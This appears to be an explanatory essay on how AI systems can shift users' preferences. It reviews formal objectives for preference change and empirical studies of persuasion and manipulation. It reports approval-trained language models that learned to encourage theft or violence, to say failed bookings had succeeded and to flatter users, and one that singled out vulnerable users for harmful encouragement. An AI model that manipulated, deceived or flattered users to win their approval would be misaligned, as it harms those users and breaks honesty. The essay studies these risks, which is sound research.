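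A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every reachable θ. In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob's original self rates each showing at −100, and the believer rates it at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, using whichever self he has at the time, will convert him, because three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

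Even after adding θ to the ordinary state, the designer still has to decide how much weight to give the believer's satisfaction against the original Bob's objection.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that decision. The last column below applies each of them to the painter.

| Objective | Which preferences judge each step | Best plan for the painter |
| --- | --- | --- |
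| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Always climb |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Always climb |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Always paint |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Always paint |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but the AI must leave their natural course unchanged | Always paint |
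| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking only one step ahead | Always paint |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All reachable ones, none of which may fare worse than if the AI did nothing | Always paint |

Real-time and final reward can both give a planner reason to influence the person. Under real-time reward, changing the person sacrifices some reward, so it is worthwhile only over a long enough period. For the painter, always climbing yields more total reward than always painting in games of four weeks or more. Carroll and colleagues consider people with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. They prove that a planner with a long enough horizon will bring about the change if the average reward available afterwards exceeds the best average without it. Final reward doesn't count the earlier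 self's preferences, so i would turn j into a climber even in a one-week game.

Some existing training objectives resemble these. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time uses something like real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Developers commonly train language models on human comparisons of finished answers. This is closer to final reward, because an answer may already have flattered or misled the person judging it.

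Maximising initial reward can lock people in, even though it seems to remove the incentive. If j had started as a climber, i would keep recommending climbing, and if j drifted back to painting, i would convert it again whatever it now wanted. Maximising initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

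Natural shifts reward fails Derek in the same way, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. It also does not reward the AI for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, which leaves the AI with nothing to do in most of the examples.

A myopic system can still influence people. Clickbait, for example, earns more immediate reward even though it makes users lose trust in the recommendations, a harm that would show up over a longer horizon. Maximising a privileged reward works if the designer knows which preferences are correct, but the other objectives were meant to avoid having to decide that.

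Carroll and colleagues themselves propose ParetoUD. A plan is "unambiguously desirable" (UD) if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among UD plans, the AI picks one that no other plan can beat in one version's rating without doing worse in another's. Climbing is not UD, because the painter rates inaction at 20 and anything else lower. If the painter valued climbing at 2 as well, always climbing would be UD, since the painter would rate it at 20, the same as inaction, and the climber would rate it at 30, compared with 0 for inaction.

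The test often permits only inaction, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. It also lets the preferences held in any reachable cognitive state rule out an action, even if only manipulation could produce that state. If some scheme could turn j into a gambler who hates climbing, the gambler's preferences could rule out a climbing lesson even though nobody intended to use the scheme.

### Leaving a variable out of the objective

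Another approach avoids ranking preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the agent to ignore any benefit it gets by changing the delicate part. The agent evaluates each action as though that part would develop as it would under some default action.

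They illustrate this with an agent carrying out an errand before an ice cream melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates as though the person will stay put, so it sees no gain in pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

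This flexibility prevents one kind of lock-in. When j's tastes are the protected variable, an agent serving j recommends painting for as long as j prefers painting. If j befriends climbers and comes to prefer climbing, the agent recommends climbing instead.

But even with no incentive to change j's tastes, i may still change them by accident. If i is paid per sale and evaluates every plan as though j's tastes were fixed, it expects no sales from any plan, so it ranks them all equally, including any that would change j's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They say that stability is hard to prove.

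In one simulation, a recommender system served ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever it showed them. Protecting users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, though accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

The objective is also hard to compute. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the effects it depends on, so designers have to simulate or assume how a person's preferences would have developed under the default action. Carroll and colleagues class the proposal with natural shifts reward, so the Derek objection applies to it too. A tutor that treats a pupil's interests as protected also gets no reward for helping the pupil develop a new one.

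### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the people who rate it. They trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that other language models simulated. The model started with safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to:

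- encourage simulated therapy clients who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence;
- tell customers that a failed booking had succeeded;
- play down the risks when undecided users asked about trying something harmful;
- agree with users' political views, however extreme.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

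Countermeasures had mixed results. Safety examples had little effect on harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but they improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

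This is good evidence that approval is a risky training signal, but weaker evidence about changing preferences. The therapy and political models mostly exploited what users already wanted. Only the model advising undecided users gained by changing what those users did. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten. They did not test the models on real users.

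Real users do seem to approve of some of this behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that advice from a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, yet they trusted that AI more and were more likely to return to it.

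### How far assistants move people

The evidence is strongest for changes in belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting the model to supply more information, and where they made it more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

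*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as beliefs. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in half of these conversations and not to deceive in the other half.

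In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained manipulative tactics when the model had instructions to use them, and 8.8% when it did not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, and they did not differ significantly. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen existing preferences. The frequency of manipulative tactics was therefore a poor guide to how much the model influenced people.

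Evidence on values is thinner. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed them with a chatbot. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5:

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
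| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The flat average after neutral conversations does not rule out drift as the explanation, since drift from above and below would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that do rule it out. But participants changed their ratings of cases they had just discussed, and this does not show that their underlying values changed.

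In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

Most of this gap seems to come from the human conversations. The published group sizes imply that about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had chosen AI beforehand. The questions asked before and after differed slightly, so the comparison is rough. Participants also found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so they may just have learned what it could do. An I-POMDP can represent that as a change of belief with a constant frame.

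In a 28-day trial with OpenAI and 981 participants, Shi and colleagues found that daily chatbot conversations shifted preferences away from people and towards AI, but only when the topics were personal. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the type of conversation researchers assigned had no significant effect on the trial's other outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this does not show that the extra use caused them.

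### Teaching, therapy and manipulation

An objective that penalises all influence would rule out much of what people want from others. Pupils go to teachers to develop interests as well as learn facts, and patients may go to therapists to stop wanting something. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an AI tutor or therapist.

One way to tell such influence from manipulation is by its method. For Akbulut and colleagues, a rational persuader is open about the goal and offers evidence the other person can examine, while a manipulator bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning. They count manipulation as a harm in itself, even if the person ends up better off. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective.

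The two definitions can give different results. When Gemini had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive, more than nine in ten of its policy replies contained none of the listed tactics. Most of those replies would not count as manipulation under the tactic-based definition, but all of them would under the hidden-objective definition. A therapist who agrees the aims of treatment with the patient is not manipulative under either definition.

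Influence can also be judged by its results. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That standard is hard to apply before a system is released, and someone has to decide whose preferences define harm, since the climber in the example sees none.

Sharma and colleagues ask whether a judgement is authentic, meaning that it fits the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations. They draw on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who aimed to help clients find their own values rather than adopt the therapist's. Authenticity is a good standard for therapy but is difficult to observe. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation.

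Consent may be the most practical test of whether influence is acceptable. A painter who asks for climbing lessons, hoping to come to love climbing, has a preference about their own future preferences. The DR-MDP can't represent such preferences explicitly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding them by letting reward functions score the change from one θ to another. But advance consent has limits, because people often fail to foresee how they will feel after a change. Hula and colleagues assume this of their irritable players.

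People also withdraw consent. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order some. If she has changed her mind on reflection, the assistant should probably obey. But if it has spent months soothing her worries about her health because that made her more satisfied, it has partly caused her new instruction.

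Asking Alice whether she feels manipulated may not help. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that an AI system could also change users' views of what counts as manipulation.
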